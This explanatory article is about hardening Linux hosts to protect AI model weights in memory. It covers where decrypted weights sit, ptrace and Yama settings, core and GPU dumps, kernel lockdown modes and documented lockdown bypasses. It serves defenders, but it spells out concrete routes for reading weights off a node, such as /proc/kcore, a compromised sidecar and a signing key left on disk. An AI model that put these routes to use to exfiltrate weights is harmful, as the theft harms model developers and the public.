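# Host hardening to restrict memory access on AI serving and training nodes

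## Where do decrypted weights sit on an AI node, and who can read them?

Host hardening means configuring a server so that the software on it, including anything an attacker starts there, can do little beyond the server's own job. On the machines that train and serve large AI models, much of this work protects the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Operators encrypt weights on disk and on the network, but GPUs, the processors that run the models, compute on unencrypted data. Each node (one server with its CPUs, main memory, GPUs, network cards and operating system) therefore holds readable weights while it works. Hardening cannot remove those copies, but it can reduce how many programs, people and devices can read them.

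*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why weights deserve more protection than code or training data. Rebuilding a model's weights requires the training hardware, data and methods. Someone who steals the weights needs only a description of the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

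### The path from disk to GPU

An illustrative node with eight GPUs serves a model of 70 billion parameters. At two bytes (16 bits) per parameter, the weights take up 140 GB, and each GPU holds an eighth of them, or 17.5 GB. This model is modest in size, since RAND already put the weights of the largest models in the terabytes in 2024.

The weight files reach the node encrypted, and the node obtains a key, usually from a separate key-management service. Some vendors want to tie this step to the hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, described one such scheme from the company OPAQUE, whose public demonstration still ran on synthetic evidence instead of real chips. Whatever the conditions for releasing the key, decryption normally takes place in main memory, and where the plaintext lands depends on which software does the decrypting:

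- With full-disk encryption, the kernel (the core of the operating system, which runs with full CPU privilege and controls all memory) decrypts each block as it reads it. Plaintext then fills the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copies of file contents.
- If the serving program decrypts the files itself, the page cache holds only ciphertext and the plaintext appears in the program's own memory.
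- If a start-up script decrypts the files into a file system that lives in main memory, plaintext files stay there under ordinary file permissions until something deletes them.

The weights pass through main memory on their way to the GPUs. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) analyses the start-up of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. vLLM's default loader maps the weight files into memory, so that their contents appear as a range of the program's own addresses, and loads them into CPU memory before any transfer to a GPU. *InstantInfer* (2026) also describes this as the traditional sequence, with one tensor (a block of weights) at a time going from disk to host memory and then to GPU memory. Each access to a mapped file also brings that part of it into the page cache (*UMLoad*, 2026). The transfer then either reads the mapped pages directly or goes through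 staging buffers. These buffers are usually pinned, which means that the kernel will not move them or swap them out, and the GPU can read them by direct memory access (DMA), without the CPU copying the data.

A node with eight GPUs usually runs one worker process for each, and the workers exchange data through shared memory, which every process that maps it can read. Whether weights pass through it depends on the loader. Some newer loaders place tensors in the GPU without first staging them in host memory. Kabakibo and colleagues found that one of these, CoreWeave Tensorizer, cut loading time this way to between 53 and 60 per cent of the default. It is designed for speed, but it also leaves less plaintext in main memory, unless the CPU must first decrypt the file there. On machines where the CPU and GPU share one physical memory, the subject of *UMLoad*, the GPU can use the cached file pages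 directly as its weights, leaving a single copy that both can reach.

Decrypted weights end up in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory packaged with each GPU. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), they stay there in plaintext as long as the service runs, and the GPU reads them for every piece of output without changing them. Serving software also places them in large contiguous blocks, in the order it loads them. A thief with a raw dump of the memory can therefore work out the layers and tensor shapes, even without the serving program's own records.

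### Copies that outlast loading

| Place | Plaintext on the example node | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Page cache | up to 140 GB, if the kernel decrypts the disk | until the kernel needs the space or an operator clears it |
| Files in main memory | 140 GB, if a script decrypts them there | until deletion |
| The serving program's memory | up to 140 GB during loading | until the program frees it and something overwrites it |
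| Pinned buffers | one portion of the weights at a time | often as long as the program runs |
| HBM | 17.5 GB on each GPU | as long as the service runs |

The page cache is the easiest of these to overlook. Kabakibo and colleagues ran most of their tests with the weight files already cached. To measure loading from disk, they had to flush the cache between runs, because the cached copy outlived the process that created it. With models of up to 14 billion parameters, flushing changed total start-up time by a factor of only 1.04, because loading the weights made up 7 to 10 per cent of it. At the 25 GB per second that their disks delivered, rereading the 140 GB in the example would take a little under six seconds.

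Other operators have reason to keep more decrypted weights in memory, because doing so can shorten start-up. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) puts weight loading at 5 to 11 per cent of a cold start, in line with the vLLM study, but also describes DeepServe, which preloads models into host memory when it predicts a request for them. *Tangram* (2025) describes a prototype that combined several published ways of shortening start-up. Once these had removed the other delays, loading was the largest part of the time that remained, so Tangram keeps the weights of inactive models in GPU memory. A node tuned in this way may hold readable copies of several models, including some that nobody is using.

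### How training differs

During training, the weights change at every step, and the node also stores data for the optimizer, the rule that updates them. Adam, the most common type of optimizer, keeps two running averages for each parameter. If the weights and averages are all stored at 32 bits, they take up 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB for the example model, which a training job would normally spread over several nodes. The job also regularly writes checkpoints so that it can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint usually travels from HBM through main memory to storage, so plaintext weights return to main memory throughout the run, whereas a serving node needs them there mainly at start-up. A thief can take the weights from a checkpoint without the optimizer's data.

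Jain and colleagues regard training as less exposed than serving, since the parameters are short-lived and stay on a few tightly managed clusters, while serving puts copies of a finished model on rented machines in many places. Their argument is sound for outsiders who share the infrastructure, but much weaker for an attacker on the node itself, because a checkpoint from late in training is already close to the finished model.

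### How the CPU and the kernel keep readers apart

Ordinary programs, including vLLM, run in user space, without CPU privilege, and use virtual memory addresses rather than physical ones. The CPU translates each virtual address through page tables, which the kernel maintains for every process. These tables map the process's virtual pages, usually 4 KB each, to physical pages. The example model fills about 34 million such pages. A process cannot load the contents of a physical page unless its page tables have an entry for that page.

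On 64-bit Linux, the kernel's own page tables include the direct map, a region of the kernel's address space through which it can reach all physical memory. A page of weights in a program's private memory therefore also has an address in the direct map, where any code running in the kernel can read it. On servers whose GPUs connect over PCIe, the standard internal bus, the direct map does not include HBM, but the GPU driver runs in the kernel and controls the channels through which the CPU reaches that memory.

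Processes run by root, the administrator account, normally run in user space. Like any other process, a root process has page tables and must make system calls, the kernel's entry points for programs, to do anything outside its own memory. Root is powerful because it passes permission checks that would stop other users. Linux divides this power into about forty capabilities. For example, CAP_SYS_PTRACE covers inspecting the memory of other processes, and CAP_SYS_MODULE covers loading new code into the kernel. An operator can withhold a capability from a process that otherwise runs as root.

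### Five positions from which to read the weights

- Another unprivileged process runs on the node under an ordinary account, perhaps a monitoring agent or a helper program that an attacker has taken over. It can read its own pages, the files that permissions allow it to open, and any shared memory that another program has left open to it.
- Root, unless something restricts it, can open any file, including decrypted ones, and can use the kernel's debugging interfaces to read other processes.
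- Code in the kernel can read all of main memory through the direct map and can direct the GPU driver. On a rented virtual machine the cloud operator's hypervisor, the layer beneath the guest's kernel, can normally read just as much.
- A device using DMA, such as a network card or another GPU, reads memory without passing through the CPU's page tables. The IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which addresses each device may reach, does the equivalent job for devices. Jain and colleagues add the case of a GPU that belongs to another customer but sits on the same high-speed interconnect.
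- A person at the hardware can attach instruments to the bus or the memory, or remove parts. Jain and colleagues cite an attack called Hermes, which rebuilt a neural network without loss from recorded PCIe traffic alone.

Jain and colleagues designed their defence, which scrambles the layout of weights in HBM, to protect against outsiders who obtain raw memory or bus traffic. They exclude attackers who control the host's operating system, because anyone who can read the mapping from virtual to physical pages can undo the scrambling.

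### Why root is not the kernel

On a default Linux installation, root can often load a kernel module and so run code in the kernel, which is why many administrators treat root access and kernel access as equivalent. Protecting weights requires keeping them separate, because kernel code enforces the restrictions on root. These restrictions include withheld capabilities, mandatory access control (system-wide rules that bind every process), and kernel lockdown, a Linux feature that denies even root certain ways of changing or reading the running kernel.

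In a root compromise, the attacker runs programs as root but the kernel is intact, so all these checks still work. In a kernel compromise, the attacker runs code in the kernel or can write its memory at will, and can therefore overwrite the checks. A claim such as "root cannot read the serving process" may be true after a root compromise, but it can't be relied on after a kernel compromise. Logs that the kernel has already sent to another machine can still be complete after a root compromise, whereas an attacker who has compromised the kernel controls what the node sends. Even the IOMMU depends on the kernel, which programs it.

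Root access and kernel access also tend to be gained differently. An attacker can become root with a stolen administrator's password, and a dishonest administrator already has root access. Reaching the kernel on a well-configured node generally requires a flaw in the kernel or one of its drivers. Such a flaw can also give an unprivileged process direct access to the kernel, bypassing every restriction the operator has placed on root.

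### RAND's security levels and the draft SL5 standard

How far an attacker gets depends heavily on their resources, which are usually ranked on the scale from RAND's 2024 report. Based on interviews with more than thirty experts, the report lists 38 ways to steal weights, estimates which attackers could manage each, and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker a system should withstand.

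| Level | Operations it should withstand | One measure for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | encryption as far as practicable |
| SL2 | professionals making opportunistic attempts | weights on servers only, keys in a management system |
| SL3 | cybercrime syndicates and insiders | access only through interfaces that make copying harder |
| SL4 | standard operations by leading state-backed groups | confidential computing, where available |
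| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | storage on a completely isolated network |

The scale covers insiders only from SL3 up, and RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. Confidential computing, the SL4 measure, runs a workload in a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operating system cannot read. The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop everyone to believing that nothing would seriously hinder a top state operation, so the upper levels are much less certain guides.

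Laboratories have not published which security level they have reached. In *Security*, a May talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and said that some researchers still had weights on their laptops. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has since listed 262 specific controls for SL3 and describes them as feasible within six to twelve months.

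In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that a purpose-built serving facility could reach SL5 with proven technology if its operators accept fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. The report is a design proposal and recommends prototyping as the next step.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for data to stay encrypted until it is inside the accelerator (the GPU or a similar chip), and for the accelerator to protect the weights even when the attacker controls the node around it. Its threat model is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The standard is a draft (version 0.1, March 2026) written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit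 whose technical group of about a hundred people includes security engineers from frontier laboratories. It adds to NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls, and concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips.

The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also give this approach high priority, ranking confidential computing for weights and other key components fourth among the most important tasks in AI security. Several of the paper's authors disclose commercial interests, though mainly in auditing, red-teaming and monitoring AI agents. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the accelerators now on sale fall short of their requirements, and Jain and colleagues believe that most models in service today run without confidential computing. On those nodes, the host's configuration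 determines which programs can read the weights.

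## How can one process read another's memory, and which settings stop it?

A process cannot load a page that its own page tables leave out, but it can ask the kernel to copy the page for it. Linux has three ordinary interfaces for this, which debuggers and cooperating programs use every day:

- ptrace is the system call behind debuggers such as gdb. One process attaches to another, stops it, and can then read and write its memory and registers, one machine word (8 bytes) at a time.
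- /proc/PID/mem, where PID is the target's process number, is a special file that stands for the target's whole address space. Reading at a given position in the file returns the memory at that address.
- process_vm_readv copies whole ranges of another process's memory in one call, without stopping the process.

Copying the example model's 140 GB word by word would take 17.5 billion ptrace calls and stall the service. The other two interfaces leave the target running, so operators cannot count on an outage to reveal theft.

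On servers with PCIe GPUs, all three return main memory, not HBM. However, a process with permission to attach can also write to its target and change what the target does next. It can therefore reach everything the target can, including the weights on the target's GPU.

### The check they share

The kernel runs one permission check for all three interfaces. Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)*, the manual page for the system call, gives its steps:

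1. A process may always read itself.
2. The target's user and group IDs must all match the caller's, or the caller must hold CAP_SYS_PTRACE in the target's user namespace (a set of accounts and capabilities that a container can have separately from the host).
3. The target's "dumpable" flag must be 1, or the caller must hold CAP_SYS_PTRACE.
4. The kernel's security modules must agree. One of them always runs, and it requires the caller to share the target's user namespace and have at least the target's capabilities, or again to hold CAP_SYS_PTRACE. Optional modules such as SELinux can add their own refusals.

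CAP_SYS_PTRACE therefore satisfies every step except those added by the optional modules. Without it, the kernel treats a root process like any ordinary user's process, which can read only other processes of the same user, here root, that have no capabilities it lacks.

The check has a weaker "read" level, which covers items such as a process's environment variables, and a stronger "attach" level, which covers its memory. In 2018 some kernel developers wanted to move process_vm_readv to the read level, since the call only reads. Kees Cook, who wrote the Yama security module, objected that this would weaken the existing model. Dobriyan (2018), in *+ mm-relax-ptrace-mode-in-process_vm_readv2.patch added to -mm tree*, replied that the model might be overzealous. The Linux man-pages' *process_vm_readv(2)* still lists the attach check for the call. This matters because Yama restricts only operations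 that need the attach check.

### Yama's four levels

Without Yama, any program can inspect every other program under the same account. Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* gives the example of a compromised chat client that attaches to the user's browser or SSH session and takes the credentials it finds there. Yama narrows this with a single number, ptrace_scope, which applies to the whole node:

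- At 0, Yama adds nothing to the check.
- At 1, the default, the target must be a descendant of the caller, unless the caller holds CAP_SYS_PTRACE.
- At 2, only processes with CAP_SYS_PTRACE may attach.
- At 3, no process may attach, and nobody can start a program under a debugger either.

Level 1 has exceptions that matter on a serving node. The process that launched the workers is their ancestor, so an attacker who takes over the launcher can read their memory. A process can also name one other process as its permitted debugger, as some browsers' crash handlers require, or lift Yama's restriction on itself. Any library loaded into the serving program could do either.

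User namespaces weaken Yama's levels 1 and 2. A process in the parent namespace has every capability, including CAP_SYS_PTRACE, inside a child namespace that its own account created. If an engineer's account starts the serving program in a container with its own user namespace, another process running under that account outside the container passes Yama's test. The Linux man-pages note that a program that tries to sandbox itself with a user namespace accidentally weakens Yama's protection.

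Anyone with CAP_SYS_PTRACE can lower Yama's `ptrace_scope` setting from 2 to 0 with a single write. Once it is 3, nobody can change it until the node reboots. Root can usually edit the start-up configuration and then trigger a reboot, so level 3 lasts only if root cannot change that configuration. The reboot clears the running service from memory, so the node must obtain the decryption key again, and the key service can refuse the request.

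### The dumpable flag

A program can protect itself, whatever the value of ptrace_scope, by setting its dumpable flag to 0. According to the Linux man page *PR_SET_DUMPABLE(2const)*, this stops the kernel from writing the program's core dumps (files that record a process's memory when it crashes) and prevents other processes from attaching to it. The flag also applies to the weaker read check, which Yama doesn't restrict.

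The serving program has to clear the flag itself after it starts. According to the manual page for execve, the call that starts a new program, the kernel normally sets the flag back to 1 each time a process makes that call. Clearing the flag in a wrapper script that then launches the server therefore has no effect. The kernel also clears the flag when a process changes its user, but this doesn't help either, because a container runtime typically switches to the service account before it starts the server.

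With this setting, engineers lose the server's crash dumps and can no longer inspect the server with tools run from the same account. Root processes with CAP_SYS_PTRACE still pass the check.

### Capabilities, accounts and process namespaces

Every process has a bounding set, which limits the capabilities that it and its descendants can gain by starting programs. Once an operator removes a capability from the set, nothing can add it back. Docker, a common program for running containers, leaves CAP_SYS_PTRACE out of the set by default. On most distributions, the first process is systemd, which starts all the other services. An operator can configure it to give up CAP_SYS_PTRACE at boot, so that no later service or login has it. This does little good if root keeps CAP_SYS_MODULE, which allows it to load code into the kernel, where ptrace's permission checks don't apply.

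Running two processes under separate accounts makes the identity step fail. A container uses the host's user IDs unless it has its own user namespace, so two containers that both run as root count as the same user.

A process namespace gives a container its own list of processes. A program in the container cannot refer to a process outside that list, so it cannot ask the kernel to read that process's memory. The host's list includes the processes in every container. Kubernetes, which many operators use to schedule containers, runs them in groups called pods. Containers in a pod have separate process lists by default, but one line of configuration merges them, and engineers sometimes add it to make debugging easier.

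### Core dumps and kernel crash dumps

Besides the dumpable flag, two settings determine whether a crashing program leaves a dump: the size limit on core files, and whether the kernel writes the dump to a file or pipes it to another program. If a process's limit is zero, the kernel writes no file for it or its children, and raising a hard limit requires the CAP_SYS_RESOURCE capability. Many distributions configure the kernel to pipe dumps, in which case the kernel does not enforce the limit, and whether it applies depends on the receiving program.

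The second setting, core_pattern, applies to the whole node and holds the name of the file or program that receives dumps. Operators who want no dumps can name a program that discards its input. Root can rewrite the setting at any time. The kernel runs the named program as root on the host, so a process that can write to core_pattern from inside a container can escape it.

kdump does the same job for the kernel. When the kernel crashes, a second, smaller kernel starts from a reserved part of memory and saves the contents of the rest. The reservation happens at boot, so on a node without one, root cannot turn kdump on until the next reboot. A separate switch, kexec_load_disabled, blocks the loading of any new kernel image and also stays on until a reboot. It does not remove a crash kernel that is already in place, so an operator who wants no kdump has to set it before one loads.

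### GPU debugging and GPU core dumps

CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, and its debugger can print the contents of GPU memory. NVIDIA's manual for the debugger, *CUDA-GDB*, says that some Linux distributions block the debugger from attaching to a running program. It suggests running the debugger as root or setting ptrace_scope to 0, and it names the configuration file that makes the setting permanent. If an engineer once made that change permanent on a serving node, every process there runs without Yama's protection, even after a reboot. Neither workaround is available on a node where ptrace_scope is already 3.

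GPU core dumps are off by default. Whoever starts the program can turn them on with an environment variable, and since CUDA 12.1, code inside the program can also do so with a driver call. If a GPU error then occurs, the GPU's memory is saved to a file in the working directory. On the example node, a full dump from one GPU would include its 17.5 GB of weights. Another variable changes the destination and can send the dump to a command, so anyone who controls the server's environment variables can choose where the dump goes.

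By default, the program also aborts after a GPU dump, which produces an ordinary core dump. According to vLLM's *CUDA Core Dump* (2025), this second dump contains little useful information and is hard to analyse, so engineers lose little by suppressing it.

Two further switches are off by default. One makes the program halt on a GPU error and wait for a debugger, with the GPU's memory intact. The other creates a named pipe for each CUDA process that starts afterwards, and any process with permission to write to that pipe can trigger a dump.

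Engineers can often debug without the memory contents. To find where a GPU program hangs, vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* uses a triggered dump with flags that leave out the GPU's global, shared, local and constant memory. NVIDIA also provides a flag that logs the error without writing a dump file. These flags protect the weights only if the person who sets them is trustworthy, because they are set in the same environment as the switches that turn dumps on.

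NVIDIA's virtual GPUs block GPU dumps until an administrator enables debugging, and GPUs in confidential mode block them unless an administrator turns on a special developer mode.

NVIDIA controls profiling separately, as its *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* describes. After researchers used GPU performance counters for side-channel attacks in 2018, the company restricted the counters to administrators. The counters do not return memory contents, but engineers who profile inside a container have often had to start it with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which is broad enough to undo much of the container's isolation. From driver version R610, an operator can instead grant profiling to a single account through a device file.

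### What root can undo

| Setting | Does it stop root with full capabilities? | How root can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| ptrace_scope at 1 or 2 | no | one write on the running system |
| ptrace_scope at 3 | yes, for attaching | only by rebooting |
| Dumpable flag at 0 | no | no need, since CAP_SYS_PTRACE overrides it |
| CAP_SYS_PTRACE withheld from a container | only root inside it | restart the container with other settings |
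| CAP_SYS_PTRACE given up by systemd at boot | yes, for attaching | only by rebooting |
| Separate accounts | no | no need, since CAP_SYS_PTRACE overrides them |
| Separate process namespace | only root inside it | read the processes from the host |
| Core-file limit | no | raise it on the running process |
| core_pattern | no | one write on the running system |
| No memory reserved for kdump | yes | only by rebooting |
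| GPU dumps left off | no | restart the server with other variables |

The entries that hold until a reboot assume an intact kernel.

### A compromised logging sidecar

A sidecar is a helper container that runs next to the main one. Suppose the example node has a sidecar that forwards the server's logs, and an attacker takes over the sidecar while the eight workers are serving.

The operator runs both containers as the same user and merges their process lists so that the sidecar can watch the workers. If ptrace_scope is 0 and the sidecar has at least the workers' capabilities, it can attach to all eight workers, read their main memory, and control them to retrieve the 140 GB of weights from the GPUs.

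At the default ptrace_scope level of 1, the sidecar cannot attach to the workers because it is not their ancestor. It still passes the weaker read check, so it can read the workers' environment variables, which may include the credential for fetching the decryption key, and follow links in /proc into the server's file system. If a start-up script left decrypted weight files there, the attacker can copy all 140 GB as ordinary files. Raising ptrace_scope to 3 does not block any of this access. Clearing the dumpable flag in every server process closes these routes through /proc, but the sidecar can still access any storage that both containers mount.

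A sidecar that runs under a separate user account, with its own process list and no capabilities, cannot read the server's memory or environment variables because it fails the identity check at every level of ptrace_scope. It can still read its own memory, the logs, and anything the server leaves open to every account, such as shared memory with loose permissions. The main danger is a sensitive file written where the sidecar can read it. For example, if the server's working directory is also the log directory and GPU dumps are on, a GPU error can write 17.5 GB of weights there.

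A **privileged container** has every capability and access to the host's devices, including its disks and GPUs. Operators sometimes run logging agents in one to collect logs from the whole node. The container's process list may still be separate, but this offers little protection because the agent can mount the host's disks and change what the host runs. Once the agent can see the workers, it can attach to them at `ptrace_scope` levels 0 to 2, and it can lower the level itself.

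Level 3 blocks attaching even here, but the sidecar can still read decrypted files on the host, restart the server with GPU dumps enabled and, on a default installation, load code into the kernel. Interfaces to physical memory such as /dev/mem and /proc/kcore, which kernel lockdown restricts, also bypass the ptrace check. A log forwarder seldom needs any of these powers and can do the same work under a separate account with a read-only mount of the log directory.

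## What does Linux kernel lockdown block, and what does it leave open?

Settings such as ptrace_scope at 3 restrict root only while the kernel that enforces them is intact. On a default installation, root can load its own code into the kernel and bypass them. Kernel lockdown, part of Linux since version 5.4, removes that ability. Its milder mode blocks root from using interfaces that can change the running kernel, and its stricter mode also blocks those that can read kernel memory.

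### Why Secure Boot is not enough on its own

UEFI Secure Boot is a feature of a server's firmware, the built-in software that runs at power-on. The firmware checks the signature on the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and starts it only if the signature is trusted. The bootloader then checks the kernel in the same way. If an attacker replaces the kernel file on disk, the altered file fails the check and the bootloader will not start it.

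Boot-time signature checks end once the kernel is running. Matthew Garrett, the Linux developer who started the lockdown project, explained on his blog, mjg59, that root could then patch the kernel in memory and leave a program on the disk that repeats the patch after each restart. The node would boot a correctly signed kernel every time and run a modified one soon afterwards.

A running kernel can also use kexec to start another kernel without going back to the firmware. Garrett (2017), in *Why lock down the kernel*, compared this to a bootloader, which reads a file, places it in memory and jumps into it with full CPU privilege. If a signed kernel will start an unsigned one, the earlier signatures don't guarantee what ends up running.

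Before lockdown, administrators could require signatures on kernel modules, and a build option kept root from reaching ordinary RAM through /dev/mem, a special file that represents physical memory. But root could bypass such protections, for example by using kexec to change the kernel's security policy, as mjg59 (2018) pointed out in *Linux kernel lockdown and UEFI Secure Boot*. Lockdown was an attempt to close all the known routes together.

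### Seven years of argument

The idea behind lockdown is older than Secure Boot. According to Garrett, NetBSD, another Unix-like system, gained a similar feature called securelevel in 1994. In 1998, he says, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, rejected a proposal to copy it.

Garrett first posted his patches in 2012, with a new capability to control sensitive kernel access. This design conflicted with existing software because many programs drop every capability except the ones they know they need. Such a program would either drop the new capability and stop working, or keep it and be no safer than before. Garrett posted further versions in 2013 and 2014, and David Howells of Red Hat later extended the patches and audited every module parameter in the kernel.

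By 2018, many major distributions had shipped some version of the patches for about five years, and few developers still objected to the feature itself. LWN's *Kernel lockdown locked out* attributes that year's dispute to the patches turning lockdown on automatically when a machine started under Secure Boot. Torvalds held that a firmware setting should not change how the kernel behaves, and that few kernel developers would test the feature because few used Secure Boot. In Garrett (2018), *Kernel lockdown for secure boot*, Torvalds added that once he knew he was running his own kernel, he trusted it. Garrett replied that lockdown without a verified boot was "security theater", since an attacker could replace the kernel and wait for the next restart.

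Other developers answered that tampering with the boot chain and forcing a restart is often hard, especially remotely. Their point is stronger for an AI node than for a laptop, because a restart clears the decrypted weights from memory. Lockdown alone therefore gives some protection to weights already in memory, while Secure Boot matters for weights the node loads after a restart.

*Lockdown as a security module* (Corbet, 2019) described the thirty-fourth version of the patches, which seemed to Corbet to have met most of the objections. Garrett had rebuilt lockdown as a security module, like Yama, and separated it from Secure Boot. Torvalds went through the patches commit by commit because of their history (Morris, 2019, *Kernel lockdown patches for v5.4*) and merged them on 28 September 2019.

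### What each mode blocks

Lockdown's source code, Howells (2016), *Lock down the kernel*, contains the authoritative list of what it covers. The code numbers the restricted operations, starting with those that could change the kernel. The kernel refuses a program's request for one of these operations if the operation's number is no higher than the node's current lockdown level. Confidentiality mode has a higher level than integrity mode, so it blocks everything that integrity mode blocks.

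| Interface | Blocked from | What root could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned kernel modules | integrity | run any code in the kernel |
| kexec of unsigned images | integrity | replace the running kernel |
| /dev/mem, /dev/kmem and /dev/port | integrity | reach memory and devices directly |
| Direct PCI access and raw I/O ports | integrity | operate a device without going through its driver |
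| Changes to the CPU's model-specific registers | integrity | alter how the CPU enters the kernel |
| Replacement ACPI (firmware) tables | integrity | make the kernel overwrite itself while interpreting them |
| debugfs, a file system for kernel debugging | integrity | configure and drive hardware |
| Hibernation | integrity | get at the kernel's memory image on disk |
| BPF writes to user memory | integrity | alter the data of a running program |
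| /proc/kcore | confidentiality | read the kernel's address space |
| Kprobes and tracefs | confidentiality | hook kernel functions and record what passes through them |
| BPF reads of kernel memory | confidentiality | copy keys and other secrets |
| Some uses of perf, a profiling tool | confidentiality | sample data from inside the kernel |

The table leaves out a few entries for old or unusual hardware. Secondary accounts often don't distinguish clearly between the modes. The current Linux manual page, *kernel_lockdown(7)*, lists BPF and kprobes alongside /dev/mem without mentioning the modes, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that integrity mode blocks kprobes.

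### Why integrity mode does not hide the weights

Kees Cook wrote on his blog, codeblog (2020), that in integrity mode root can read kernel memory but not write it. This is a serious limitation for an operator protecting weights, because root can still do that reading through /proc/kcore.

`/proc/kcore` presents the kernel's address space as a core dump so that a debugger can inspect the live system. That address space includes the direct map, which covers nearly all of main memory. Root can therefore read the page cache, which holds up to 140 GB of decrypted files on the example node, and the serving program's private memory. These reads bypass the ptrace check, so Yama does not block them. Opening the file requires the CAP_SYS_RAWIO capability, which Docker withholds from ordinary containers but root on the host normally has.

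On most distributions, /dev/mem is a smaller danger because an older kernel build option already blocks access to ordinary RAM through it. It can still give access to device memory, but lockdown's integrity mode blocks it completely.

Integrity mode helps protect HBM. A GPU on the PCIe bus exposes windows through which the CPU can reach the GPU's registers and memory. Without lockdown, a program running as root can map those windows and bypass the GPU driver. Both lockdown modes block this, but neither restricts the requests that programs can make to the driver through its normal device files.

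### The gap that remains in confidentiality mode

Lockdown protects the kernel, but not ordinary processes such as the serving program. The list of restricted operations in its source code has no entry for ptrace, /proc/PID/mem or process_vm_readv, so even in confidentiality mode, root with CAP_SYS_PTRACE can attach to a worker and read its memory. Root can also still read decrypted files and GPU core dumps.

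Lockdown and the ptrace settings therefore depend on each other. The table shows which routes to the serving program's main memory stay open to root, assuming that the kernel has no exploitable flaw:

| Configuration | ptrace and its relatives | /proc/kcore | Unsigned module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither protection | open | open | open |
| ptrace_scope at 3 only | closed | open | open |
| Confidentiality mode only | open | closed | closed |
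| Integrity mode and ptrace_scope at 3 | closed | open | closed |
| Confidentiality mode and ptrace_scope at 3 | closed | closed | closed |

The last row has exceptions. Lockdown's restriction on BPF reads covers only kernel memory, so tracing programs that read a process's own memory have to be restricted separately. Kernel crash dumps are another exception because lockdown blocks kexec only for unsigned images. Root can still load a signed crash kernel if the operator has left memory reserved for kdump.

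An attacker who has compromised the kernel and can write to its memory can disable lockdown by setting the variable that holds the current lockdown level back to zero.

### How an operator switches it on

The standard kernel offers three ways to enable lockdown:

- A build option can force either mode, whatever the boot settings are.
- The boot parameter `lockdown=integrity` or `lockdown=confidentiality` sets the mode at start-up.
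- Root can write the name of a mode to the file /sys/kernel/security/lockdown on a running system.

A program that tries to lower the lockdown level gets an error, though it can still raise the level. Only a restart clears it. Reading the same file returns the available levels with the active one in square brackets, which is the most reliable way to check a node's current level.

Howells argued on LKML, the kernel developers' mailing list, that lockdown has to be active before any user program runs, because otherwise the kernel is open for a period. This counts against the third method. Root can also often remove the boot parameter by editing the boot configuration, unless the boot process verifies the parameters along with the kernel. Howells reported in *Kernel lockdown and secure boot* (2018) that Torvalds seemed to want the choice made at build time or not at all. A build-time choice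 is inconvenient for a general distribution, whose users want different things, but it suits a company that builds one kernel for thousands of identical serving nodes.

Whether Secure Boot turns on lockdown depends on who built the kernel. An older edition of the Linux man-pages' *kernel lockdown.7* describes lockdown as automatic on x86 and Arm machines that start under Secure Boot. The February 2026 edition no longer includes that statement, and a March 2026 copy of the source code (Howells) contains no such trigger. The automatic behaviour comes from patches that distributions add. Fedora, for instance, carried one in 2018 with a build option for locking down the kernel under Secure Boot. An operator who moves from a distribution's kernel to one built from the standard source may lose lockdown without warning.

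The older manual page also describes a key combination on an attached keyboard that lifts lockdown, if the kernel's builder has enabled that option. Servers often have a remote-management controller that can imitate a keyboard, so operators who use a patched kernel should check that the option is off.

The boot parameter `lsm=` lists the security modules to start, and according to the manual page it must include lockdown. An administrator can therefore also disable lockdown by accident, by writing this list by hand to add another module and forgetting to include lockdown.

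### Signed modules and the GPU driver

In either mode, the kernel loads a module only if it has a valid signature from a key the kernel trusts, or if the kernel's integrity subsystem, IMA, has verified it under IMA's rules.

Lockdown's requirement that kernel modules be signed affects every GPU node, because NVIDIA's data-centre driver is not part of the standard Linux source. Some distributors build the driver and sign it with the key they use for their own modules. Otherwise, the operator has to sign it and enrol the public key on each node, either in the firmware or in the bootloader's key list. The same applies to network drivers from outside the standard source.

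Many installations compile and sign the GPU driver on the node whenever the kernel changes, which leaves the private signing key on the node's disk. Root can read the key there and use it to sign any other module. The kernel would accept that module, so lockdown would no longer separate root from the kernel. Operators can avoid this by building and signing drivers on a separate machine and sending only the finished modules to the nodes. A correctly signed driver can still have flaws that let an attacker into the kernel, because the signature proves only where the driver came from.

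### Documented bypasses

Cook described lockdown as an attempt to list every interface meant to give access to the kernel, as distinct from flaws that do so by mistake. Such a list may be incomplete. In 2018, LWN reported that developers doubted anyone could ever find every hazardous operation in the kernel's many device drivers.

Lockdown's original list of restrictions was incomplete. Lynch (2022), in *powerpc/pseries*, proposed two new entries for IBM's POWER servers, where root could ask the firmware to inject hardware errors and change the kernel's description of the hardware. Developers have also added entries for the kernel's built-in debuggers, which could read and write kernel memory.

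The Xen project, which develops a hypervisor, reported a more serious case in March 2026 in its advisory *Linux privcmd driver can circumvent kernel lockdown*. The privcmd driver lets programs in a virtual machine send requests to the hypervisor. An administrator inside an ordinary guest could use it to change page tables so that user programs could write to kernel memory. Lockdown had been in the standard kernel for more than six years by then but had no entry for this driver.

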